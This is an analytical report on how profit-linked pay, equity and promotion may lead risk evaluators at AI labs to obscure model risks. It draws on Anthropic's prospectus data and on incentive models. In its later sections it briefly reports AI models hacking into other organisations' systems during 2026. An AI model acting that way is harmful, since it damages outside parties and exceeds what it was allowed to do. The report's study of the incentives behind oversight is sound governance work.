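# Paying risk staff at AI labs: how profit-linked pay can hide risks, and how to separate the two

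## Who are the risk staff, and how can company profit enter their pay?

Risk staff are employees whose job is to assess, monitor or challenge the risks the rest of their company takes. Banks have employed such people for decades as risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now employ people in similar jobs. They test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they advise whether the company should release it.

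Profit-linked pay is any pay whose value rises with the company's profit, revenue or share price. It includes equity (company shares or rights to shares) and bonuses from a profit pool. An evaluator who holds equity in her lab may lose money if her warning delays a product. Decoupling means making the value of pay independent of the company's commercial results. Bank regulators already require some decoupling for risk staff, but how far AI labs should do the same is an open question. The answer depends on which people at a lab count as risk staff and how the company's profit enters their pay.

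### The three lines at an AI lab

The three lines model, published in 2013 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, is the usual way to divide responsibility for risk. The first line builds and sells the product and manages the risks involved. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which advise and challenge the builders. The third line is internal audit, which examines everyone else's work and reports its findings to the board of directors. The IIA revised the model in 2020 and replaced its position paper in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The core structure remains, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), with the risk functions supporting the builders but keeping enough organisational separation to notice patterns and emerging risks.

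*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each line at an AI company. The builders are the researchers and engineers. Responsibility for risk starts with the research lead of each project at a smaller lab, or the manager of each AI product at a big technology company. It runs up to the executive in charge of research or product development, such as the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. These people do a good deal of risk work themselves. For example, they might retrain a model on carefully chosen data, or let customers use it only through the company's own servers, which makes misuse easier to stop. They must also tell the board how much risk remains.

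In Schuett's scheme, the challengers are the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They draft policies, train the builders, and check whether the builders' precautions work. A chief risk officer is the single person accountable for the process, and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Lawyers belong with the challengers if they only write legal opinions, and with the builders if they are responsible for making the company comply.

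Internal audit has its own head, the chief audit executive, and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. Schuett's reason for this reporting line is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information, so they need a source inside the company that the executives do not control. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also warns that the term "internal audit" is ambiguous. In corporate governance it means a specific team, independent of senior management, that evaluates how the company manages risk. When a lab's engineers test their own model, they have done an audit internally, but that does not give the lab an internal audit function. Outside organisations that test models, such as the research nonprofit METR, are not in any of the three lines because the lab does not employ them.

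Suppose a lab is preparing to release a model. The research lead's team trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards. The risk team asks whether those tests would have caught the danger, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. Internal audit asks whether the risk team does this properly and whether anyone acts on its objections.

All of this is a proposal, and Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk in any industry. Labs' own documents suggest that few have adopted it in full. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies on their published policies for managing catastrophic risks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving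 internal audit. These scores measure only what companies wrote down, so some may have auditors that their safety policies don't mention.

### Why the boundary is unclear

Schuett's scheme leaves out the technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams that many labs have. He accepts that these teams could take on the work of challenging the builders, but says they arguably should not, because in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that gave them this work would first have to persuade them that it was their responsibility, for instance through workshops.

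*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites Schuett for the three lines but, unlike Schuett, allows the second line to include the technical safety and security teams. It also has the second line report to the board or its risk committee, while the research team reports to the chief executive. A safety researcher therefore counts as a checker with access to the board under this guidance, but not under Schuett's advice.

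Each view is partly right, because safety researchers often do both kinds of work. Someone might spend the spring training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, which is product development, and the summer assessing whether those refusals hold up, which is checking. Information security staff in ordinary companies also do both. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, points out that they design and run controls, as the first line does, and also supply the expertise and challenge that define the second. He thinks the IIA's 2026 definition is now so broad that it no longer makes clear who is included. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves AI labs to decide which staff do the checking. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), signatories must define, allocate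 and document who is responsible for assessing how they handle systemic risk.

Any pay rule has to name the people it covers. In financial rules, the term "control function" covers risk management, compliance and internal audit. Applied literally at a lab, it would include a compliance lawyer but could miss the safety researcher whose test results determine whether a model is released. Job titles are therefore a poor guide. It seems better to count someone as risk staff for pay purposes if an honest finding from her could delay, restrict or stop a release, whatever her team is called. Someone who both builds safeguards and judges them would count too, at least for the judging.

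### Two weaknesses that concern incentives

Some criticism of the three lines model is about pay. In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) examined bank scandals and near-failures to see where the model had broken down. Two of the four weaknesses they identified concern incentives.

One problem is that the staff who take the risks have reasons to neglect them. A trading desk is supposed to control its own risks, but its main objective is revenue, and management had based pay more on financial results than on control. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping the bonus small and paying none of it until the employee has met a mandatory control objective. They leave open the harder question of what a bank should pay a trader who meets every control objective but earns the bank nothing. A research lead has a similar conflict if her bonus depends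 on the launch date and she is also responsible for the tests that could postpone it.

The other weakness is that the second line is too close to the people it is supposed to challenge. Arndorfer and Minto observe that most risk functions formally report to the board but are more likely to deal with senior management day to day. Control staff who work alongside the risk-takers may come to share their views over time. Arndorfer and Minto write that pay also "plays a crucial role", but they add only that banks struggle to set objectives that reward control staff for caution and still let the bank make steady profits.

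### What a pay package contains

Salary is the fixed part of pay. The company pays it whether the year goes well or badly, although someone decides each year whether to raise it.

A bonus is a cash payment on top, usually annual. Some bonuses depend on the employee's own work, and some come out of a pool. For a pool, the company sets aside a share of its profit and divides it among staff:

bonus = company profit × share of profit paid into the pool × employee's share of the pool

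If a company makes a profit of $200 million and puts 5% of it into the bonus pool, the pool is $10 million, and an employee entitled to 0.2% of the pool gets $20,000. If profit falls to $150 million, she gets $15,000 for the same work. A lab that makes no profit can base the pool on revenue instead.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option. If the fixed price is $40 and the share is now worth $100, an employee who uses the option gains $60. If the share then falls 30% to $70, the gain halves to $30. If the share is worth $40 or less, the employee would gain nothing by using the option.

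A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for the share, so before tax the unit is worth the same as the share. If the share price falls by 30%, the unit keeps 70% of its value.

Vesting is the schedule on which options or units become the employee's own. In a common four-year schedule, nothing vests in the first twelve months, then a quarter vests at once, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. An employee who leaves early normally loses whatever has not vested. Companies often make new grants every year, so a long-serving employee may always have some equity that she would forfeit by resigning. Ordinary vesting depends on how long she stays, so her equity vests even if a risk assessment she signed turns out to be wrong.

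Shares in a company that is not listed on a stock exchange are hard to sell. Employees may be able to sell theirs in a buyback, where the company purchases the shares, or in a similar arrangement called a tender offer, where the buyers may be outside investors. The company generally decides when employees can sell, which of them can, and how much. The price is often close to that of the company's latest funding round. Until there is such an offer, or the company lists its shares, an employee can own valuable shares and still have only her salary to spend.

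Variable pay, which depends on performance or results, only partly overlaps with profit-linked pay. A bonus for finding serious flaws in a model's safeguards is variable but not profit-linked. A grant of stock units fixed at hiring involves no annual judgement of performance, but its value follows the share price.

### Four routes from profit to pay

The most direct way for company profit to enter risk staff's pay is a bonus that depends on the results of the product or team whose risks they check. For example, a bank could pay the mortgage desk's compliance officer a bonus from that desk's profit, or an AI lab could pay a coding model's evaluators a bonus when the model meets its sales target or ships on time.

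If an employee's bonus comes from a company-wide pool, it depends on the results of the whole company. The product she checks affects her pay only through its contribution to those results.

*Equity.* The value of options and stock units also depends on how the whole company performs, but over a longer period than the single year a bonus pool reflects. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so news of a delayed release can lower it before the company loses any revenue.

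*Promotion.* Commercial priorities can enter an evaluator's pay without any formula, through the judgement of the head of a product division, if that person writes her performance review or decides on her promotion, next raise or next equity grant. This can happen even to someone paid only a salary, so removing her bonus and equity would not prevent it. The company would have to change who makes the decision. Companies with a remuneration committee, the board committee that sets or approves pay, could have it decide for their most senior risk staff.

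The bonus from the team under review differs from the company-wide bonus and equity because it ties pay to the overseen business rather than to the whole company. This difference matters less when the overseen business earns a larger share of company profit. Suppose bonuses rise and fall in proportion to profit, and a product's profit drops by half. An employee whose bonus comes from that product loses half of it. If the bonus comes from the company pool instead, the loss is half multiplied by the product's share of company profit. The employee would lose 5% of the bonus at a diversified bank where the product brings in 10% of profit, and 45% at a lab where one family of models brings in 90%.

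If a diversified bank pays its risk staff from the company pool, their pay therefore depends little on the profits of the desk they check. The same arrangement gives less separation at a lab that sells little besides its main model, because the pool depends mostly on that model. A lab inside a much larger company, such as Google DeepMind inside Alphabet, falls between the two, depending on how much of the parent's value comes from its AI models.

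## How are the people who judge risk at AI labs paid today?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on 26 October, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The filing and press reports on it show how much equity staff hold in total, when it vests and when they can sell it. There are no separate figures for risk staff, so the best available guide to their pay is what Anthropic gives all its staff.

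### Who judges a release

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's policy for managing catastrophic risks. In an earlier version of the policy, since replaced, Anthropic promised to keep the post and to let staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. In version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, Anthropic also gave some powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors. The trust can ask for an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose, and can approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects.

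The Responsible Scaling Officer's pay is not public. Financial Express (2026), summarising the prospectus, gives individual pay figures for the chief executive, president and chief financial officer, but none for a risk post.

At OpenAI, the head of Preparedness leads work on catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so outsiders know about its equity mainly from funding rounds, staff share sales and disputes such as the one over its 2024 exit agreements, which threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity. Outsiders may soon learn more, because OpenAI is eager to list in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, and would then have to publish its own prospectus. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are already listed, but their accounts cover very large workforces, so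 outsiders can learn little from the company totals about a small group of evaluators.

The research for this section did not cover who approves releases at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, how those labs pay their staff, or current job listings at any lab, so one of the labs may already pay its risk staff under a separate plan.

### How much equity Anthropic's staff hold

At 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Intrinsic value is what the holders would gain if they could use every option at once:

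intrinsic value = (estimated value of a share − exercise price) × number of options

The average exercise price, the price at which holders can buy the shares, was $2.89. Options worth $50.1 billion had already vested, and holders still had to earn the other $48.1 billion, mostly by staying at the company.

Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of expense on restricted stock units that it had not yet recorded. Accountants value these units at the share price on the day they are granted and spread the expense over the period in which employees earn them, in this case an average of 2.1 more years. The figure is therefore neither cash owed to staff nor the current value of their units. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports that 1.03 billion units were outstanding at 30 September, worth about $85 billion at the $83 offering price.

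NDTV Profit calculated an average of $43.9 million in equity per Anthropic employee by dividing $232.5 billion, a total that includes the shares behind 1.77 billion options, by 5,300 employees. This average is a poor guide to anyone's pay. It is too high for current staff because former employees own some of the equity but aren't in the headcount. It also leaves out what holders must pay to exercise their options, though subtracting that would lower the average by only about $1 million.

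A bigger problem is that the holdings are very uneven. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of the present staff arrived later. The options seem to belong mostly to early employees. In February 2026, Anthropic granted its top executives options at an exercise price of $17.66, about six times the average exercise price. The average would be higher if many of the options were that recent.

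According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community. The company also had a safety team before it had a product, so some of the people who now judge its models are quite possibly among its largest employee shareholders. Anthropic's published totals do not show whether this is true, because they do not divide the equity by type of job.

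None of the press accounts of the prospectus mentions a separate pay plan for risk staff or an exemption from equity. This is only weak evidence that neither exists, since Anthropic could pay a small team differently without describing this to investors.

Under a new share purchase plan that Financial Express describes, Anthropic staff will also be able to spend up to 15% of their pay on company shares at a 15% discount. A second plan lets Anthropic set aside up to another 5% of its outstanding stock for staff awards each year from 2027 to 2036.

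### What the stock units depended on

Anthropic attached two conditions to its stock units, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Most awards require four years of service, and no units could vest until the registration statement for the IPO took effect.

Before November, an evaluator paid in stock units had received no shares from them, even if she had worked at Anthropic for years. Her equity and that of her colleagues depended on the listing as well as on the share price. A finding serious enough to alarm investors could have delayed the listing and therefore their shares.

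The listing met that condition for everyone at once, so most holders now only have to stay at the company. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned in September over safety concerns.

### When staff can sell

While Anthropic was private, its staff depended on the company to arrange sales of their shares. In April 2026 it completed a tender offer for 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, about $4.66 billion in total. IBTimes UK notes that the offer was open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees, and that the filing does not show how much any of them sold.

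Staff have been able to sell shares in stages since the listing. Eligible holders could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. An employee with 10,000 vested shares could therefore have sold 1,000 in November and will be able to sell 3,500 early next year. Terms differ between holders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists more than twenty dates, running to late 2027, on which different groups' shares become eligible for sale.

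After those two opportunities, most employees will need a 10b5-1 plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Under US securities rules, this is a written commitment to sell a given number of shares at a given price on a given date. Employees can set one up only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. They must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many of them. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, said companies have generally applied such requirements only to senior people.

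The main purpose of restricting share sales is to prevent insider trading while letting managers speak openly to staff about sensitive matters. The restriction suits a lab's risk staff in one respect, because an evaluator who sees a bad test result on Monday cannot sell her shares on Tuesday. But she still owns the shares while she decides how to write up the result. An employee who wanted to remove her conflict of interest by selling all her shares would need many months, and might receive new grants in the meantime.

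### How far the share price moves

The value of Anthropic shares has changed a lot in a short time. The table below shows what 10,000 shares were worth before tax on several dates. The high and low after the listing come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the latest closing price comes from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

| Date | Price of one share | Value of 10,000 shares |
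| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025, estimated value | $17.66 | $176,600 |
| April 2026, tender offer | $25.91 | $259,100 |
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $830,000 |
| 19 November, highest price of the day | $115.10 | $1,151,000 |
| 25 November, lowest price of the day | $73.85 | $738,500 |
| 3 December, closing price | $121.04 | $1,210,400 |

Between 25 November and 3 December this holding gained about $472,000, or 64%. It had lost almost as much in the six days before. Most staff could sell only a small part of what they owned, so they could do little about either change.

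The early fall in the share price had no obvious connection with the safety of Claude. Hindustan Times attributed it to a broader sell-off in technology shares and to complaints about how the company and its bankers had distributed the stock. An evaluator's wealth can change by several years' salary in a week, even if she found nothing that week.

Anthropic's options now rise and fall in value almost exactly as its shares do. At the 3 December close, exercising an option at the average price of $2.91 would have brought a gain of $118.13. If the share price then fell by 30%, that gain would fall by 31%. The two percentages are similar because the share price is about forty times the average exercise price, whereas options are much more volatile than shares when the share price is near the exercise price. So for most long-serving staff, it makes little difference whether they hold options or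 shares.

### The executives and directors who hear the warnings

Risk staff usually advise someone more senior, who makes the decision. At Anthropic, the senior people's pay depends even more clearly on the share price. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received a package worth $17.96 million in 2025. Salary made up less than 4% of it, equity about 74%, and personal security and a share buyback most of the rest. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received the same salary and equity awards.

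Their salaries have since risen to $1.38 million each. In February and July 2026 each also received new awards of about 2.9 million stock units and 1.4 million options. If these awards vest in full, they would be worth about $500 million per person at the 3 December share price, more than 350 times the salary.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has a salary of $1.25 million. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* reports that he sold shares for $75.2 million on 27 November. That is about sixty times his annual salary.

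Mint (2026) reported that the seven co-founders, including the Amodeis, each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering. At the final price of $83, that would have brought each $280 million. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their equity. They must generally keep their remaining shares for up to a year, but may transfer up to 29% of them from about halfway through that period.

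Anthropic has rules on executive pay, but Financial Express describes none that depends on safety. The company can claw back pay, meaning recover it after the executive has received it, if it has to correct its published accounts. A chief executive who approved a release against the risk team's advice would not lose pay under this rule, however badly the release went, unless the accounts were also wrong. Executives also may not hedge their shares, meaning buy protection against a fall in the price. Shareholders generally like such bans because they keep executives exposed to the company's results. If a ban applied to a risk officer, it would stop her from hedging to reduce her own conflict of interest.

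After the listing, a compensation committee, Anthropic's version of a remuneration committee, oversees executive pay. Under the new policy, its outside directors each get $100,000 a year in cash, plus fees for committee work, and $325,000 a year in restricted stock units. Excluding committee fees, equity is 76% of the total. In 2025 the only director whose pay Anthropic disclosed, Jay Kreps, received $200,000, all in cash. The listing has therefore tied board pay more closely to the share price, at least for directors who used to receive only cash.

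### The exception of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are the only group at Anthropic that the company says it intends to keep free of any stake in its success. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested" people with knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security, and the trust as a body meant to act independently. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to the company's profits or value but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors, who together will make up a majority of the board.

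Before the listing, when Anthropic first announced the trust, it wrote that it had designed the arrangements to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic" (quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*). It said this would give the trustees enough independence to balance the public's interests against those of the stockholders. The same reasoning supports separating risk staff's pay from profit. Anthropic accepted it for a handful of people at the top of the company, but nothing in the reports on the prospectus suggests that it has done the same for the staff who test the models.

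The trustees choose directors, receive briefings and can call for outside reviews, but they depend on employees with equity to tell them what the models can do. The directors they elect may have a financial interest too, because the reported pay policy for outside directors makes no exception for those the trust chooses.

A trustee can also leave for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026. In August he stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He now reports to Daniela Amodei. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares while in office protects a trustee's independence less if the trustee can take an executive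 job, which normally comes with equity, within the year. A waiting period between the two roles would deal with this.

Anthropic's founders together hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, though not on the election of the trust's directors. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. In his newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the most equity in Anthropic can overrule the trustees, who are the only people the company has tried to keep free of equity.

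## How can profit-linked pay lead risk staff to obscure risks?

An evaluator who owns shares in her lab could obscure a model's risks without lying. To assess a model for release, she makes many small judgements about what to test, how hard to look for problems and how to describe the results. Her financial interest could influence any of these judgements, usually without producing a false statement that someone else could find.

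### What counts as obscuring

Risk staff obscure a risk when the prospect of gain leads them to give the people who decide on a release a more reassuring picture than the evidence supports. The evidence includes whatever a reasonable check would have found, so an evaluator can obscure a risk by not looking for it.

Suppose a lab asks her whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's computer network. The table shows her assessment from planning to delivery.

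| Form of obscuring | Stage | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowing the scope | Planning | She tests the model on its own, without the hacking software an attacker would give it |
| Choosing a lenient threshold | Setting the pass mark | She counts the model as dangerous only if it completes a whole attack without help |
| Testing less thoroughly | Running the tests | She stops after 20 attempts, though an attacker could make hundreds |
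| Softening a conclusion | Writing the report | The model broke into three of ten test networks, and she writes that it "showed some limited ability" |
| Reporting late | Passing on the result | She holds back a worrying result for more checks until after the launch |
| Lying | Any stage | She deletes the successful attacks from the results |

Only lying requires her to know the truth and hide it. She could do any of the others on purpose or while believing that she was being sensible.

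The number of attempts affects whether an evaluator finds a danger. If the model's attacks succeed 2% of the time, she will miss the danger in about two out of three tests with 20 attempts each, but less than 2% of the time with 200 attempts. If she stopped at 20, she could still truthfully report that she saw no successful attack, and she might have stopped because she had a busy week.

Risk staff can also have a good reason to report late, since checking results a second time protects the lab from false alarms. But if a staff member repeats only the tests that found a risk, her results will be biased, because she can correct false alarms but not tests that wrongly found no risk.

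Small concessions also compound. If four separate choices each lower the estimated risk by a quarter, the final estimate is less than a third of what it should be. A colleague who reviewed any one of those choices might find it reasonable.

Experiments can test whether money shifts people's judgement without their noticing. But someone could also obscure a risk knowingly, because they calculate that doing so would earn them more.

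### The price of a warning

Suppose the evaluator has found something that would delay a major release. If she cared only about money, she would compare two amounts:

cost of reporting = value of her holding × fall in company value from the delay + any career cost

cost of silence = chance that the danger later comes to light × the loss that follows

A risk employee who reports a risk might get a poor review or lose a promotion to someone else. If she stays silent, her later losses include the fall in her shares and, if colleagues learn that she knew, the damage to her career.

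Leave careers aside for now, and say she holds $3 million in shares. If the delay takes 4% off the company's value, reporting costs her $120,000. If she stays silent and the model later causes an incident that takes off 30%, she loses $900,000. All these figures are illustrative. The break-even point is:

$120,000 ÷ $900,000 = about 13%

Her equity therefore gives her a reason to stay silent only if the chance of the incident is below about 13%. Above that, it gives her a reason to speak up, because she would share in the company's loss. This is more reassuring for ordinary product failures than for catastrophic risks, which an evaluator may well consider real but only a few per cent likely.

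The calculation assumes that her report would prevent the incident. If it would only halve the chance of the incident, that chance would have to be about 27% before reporting was better for the value of her equity.

The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of her holding, and would be the same with $300,000 in shares. The size matters once she cares about anything besides money. Suppose the chance of an incident is 5%, and she would give up $50,000 to avoid keeping quiet about it. Her expected loss is $45,000 if she keeps quiet and $120,000 if she reports, so keeping quiet saves her $75,000. That is more than the $50,000 she would give up, so she keeps quiet. With a tenth of the shares, keeping quiet would save her only $7,500, and she would report.

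She also has to estimate the chance herself. If it is really 20% but she has persuaded herself that it is 10%, she will think her equity gives her a reason to stay silent when it actually gives her a reason to report.

Career costs complicate the case for decoupling. If reporting would cost her $50,000 in lost promotion, and being found to have stayed silent would cost her $200,000, the break-even chance of an incident with the $3 million holding is $170,000 ÷ $1,100,000, or about 15%. If the lab paid her entirely in cash, it would be $50,000 ÷ $200,000, or 25%. Without equity, she would lose less from reporting but also less from an incident. At a 5% chance of an incident, removing her equity cuts the financial advantage of silence from $115,000 to $40,000. At a 20% chance, it turns a $50,000 advantage for reporting into a $10,000 advantage for silence.

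So removing equity helps most with dangers that are serious but unlikely. For more likely dangers, a lab would also have to make sure that staff could give warnings without damaging their careers.

### Would investors punish a delay?

The illustrative 4% is a large loss at a company the size of Anthropic. Its market value was $1.2 trillion on its second day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), so 4% would be $48 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, a prospectus figure given in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market report. At that rate, if every customer stopped paying for six weeks, the company would lose about $7.8 billion in revenue, less than 1% of its value.

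A delay would cost 4% only if investors took it as bad news about growth. They might, since they were valuing Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the past year, which makes sense only if they expect those sales to grow enormously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, an evaluator who holds back one model may also slow development of the next.

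Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi modelled a chief executive who learns before investors do that the company's growth prospects have worsened, in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives*. In their model, stock pay makes the executive work harder, but it also leads the executive to hide the bad news and make poor investments to keep up the pretence. The shares become overvalued and later crash. In an earlier version of the paper, Benmelech and colleagues found the problem especially severe at growth firms. A risk evaluator does not choose the company's investments, so only part of the model applies to her. But she too may learn bad news before investors do, and own shares that would fall if they heard it.

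By contrast, Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, and a $3 million holding would have gained about $476,000 that day.

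The shares joined the MSCI indices that day, which forced index funds to buy them, and investors were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations. Another German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell what moved the share price. The day's trading therefore does not show that investors like delays. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

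The announcement also differed from an evaluator's warning. Management chose the delay, presented it as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Investors were already partly prepared, because the prospectus had disclosed an earlier training delay over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They would have learned something worse about the product if an evaluator had found that a finished model was dangerous.

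If an evaluator expects investors to reward caution, her equity gives her no reason to hide a finding that would cause a delay. Her incentive depends on how she expects investors to react, and she may have little evidence for predicting that.

### When the later loss never reaches her

In the basic case, the evaluator still owns all her shares when the incident happens. If she sells some first, she avoids part of the loss that was supposed to make her speak up.

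Suppose she makes her finding just before she sells 45% of her shares, the most that Anthropic's staged rules will let eligible staff sell by early next year. If she stays silent and sells at the full price, an incident will cost her $495,000 instead of $900,000, so the break-even chance of an incident rises from 13% to 24%. If she could sell 87% of her shares in time, even an incident that was certain to happen would cost her slightly less than the delay.

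Insider-trading law forbids a risk employee to sell company shares on the basis of a risk she has found. But if she signed a selling plan months earlier, the plan will keep selling her shares while she stays quiet, so she can benefit from putting off a difficult conversation about the risk without timing any sales herself.

Longer vesting would keep her exposed to the later loss. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly argues that senior managers whose pay vests over a longer period are less likely to sell soon, so they worry less about a short-term fall and should be more willing to disclose bad news. This is a hypothesis about what managers tell investors, and it assumes that the bad news eventually reaches the share price.

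Harm caused by an AI lab's models may not reduce the lab's profits. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 in which labs' models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations that Anthropic declined to name. A lab's shareholders lose money from such incidents only if customers leave, victims sue, regulators act or investors become nervous.

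Suppose an incident does $20 billion of damage to outsiders, and the lab pays $1 billion in compensation but suffers no other loss. If the lab is worth $1.2 trillion, the evaluator's $3 million holding would fall by $2,500, while reporting the risk would cost her $120,000. Considering only her shares, she would be better off staying silent even if she were certain the incident would happen.

The harm may also take time to be discovered, or may never be traced to the lab. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a security test, and Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Nobody has shown that pay affected either case. But an evaluator deciding whether to stay silent about a risk would have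 to multiply the chance of an incident by the chance that anyone traces it to her employer.

The other extreme is a disaster large enough to destroy the company. Her shares cannot fall below zero, so she can lose at most $3 million on them, even if the disaster also kills millions of people. The break-even chance is then $120,000 ÷ $3 million, or 4%. If she put the chance of such a disaster at 3%, which would be appalling for the public, she would still expect her equity to be worth more if she stayed silent.

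Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Owning shares gives an evaluator a financial stake only in the stockholders' interests, though she may care a great deal about the others.

### Why careful work can lose out

So far the evaluator has already found the danger. Pay can also affect whether she finds it, by changing how she spends her time.

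Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who need several kinds of work from one person but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. The bonus encourages teachers to teach the basic skills in the test. Critics prefer a fixed wage because they fear the bonus would also lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not cover.

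Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when the critics are right. In their model, an employee's pay is:

pay = fixed amount + bonus rate × measured result

They apply it to a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail. The builder finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and he will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The job is worthless to the owner if the builder ignores detail completely.

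On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he follows the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a small bonus for finishing on time, each hour the builder moves from detail to speed earns him more without tiring him more, so he moves them all. He finishes on time, but the work is worthless. A penalty for finishing on time would be no better, because he would neglect speed altogether and work fewer hours. The best bonus rate is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risky pay.

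An evaluator might spend 25 hours a week running standard tests and 15 looking for failures that nobody has thought of. Her manager can count the tests. If the lab pays her for each one, she has a reason to spend all 40 hours on them, and she will look more productive. A danger can then stay hidden without her concealing it, because she never does the few hours of open-ended searching that would have revealed it.

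This result is extreme because the model lets hours move freely between the two tasks. Most evaluators take some pride in their work and would not abandon the search for a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the less extreme case, in which the employee does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. In words:

best bonus = (value of the measured work − value of the work it displaces) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

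The allowance for risk is larger when the measure is unreliable or the employee dislikes uncertain pay. Without that allowance, if each extra standard test is worth $1,000 to the lab but displaces searching worth $800, the best bonus is $200 per test. If the displaced searching is worth more than $1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the lab should pay no bonus for tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite pay practices that fit their theory. In American fast food, a franchisee typically keeps at least 90% of sales revenue, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain usually gets no explicit bonus for profit or sales. A strong bonus might lead the manager to neglect things that matter to the chain but are hard to measure, such as the long-term value of the business. These pay practices could have other explanations, and none of the evidence is about people who check risks.

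The model applies most directly to bonuses for launching on time or completing a set number of evaluations. It applies more loosely to equity, because the share price doesn't measure the evaluator's own output. But the share price does react to launches and revenue, and investors can seldom see how thoroughly she tested unless something goes wrong. How much equity influences her daily choices depends on how much those choices affect the share price.

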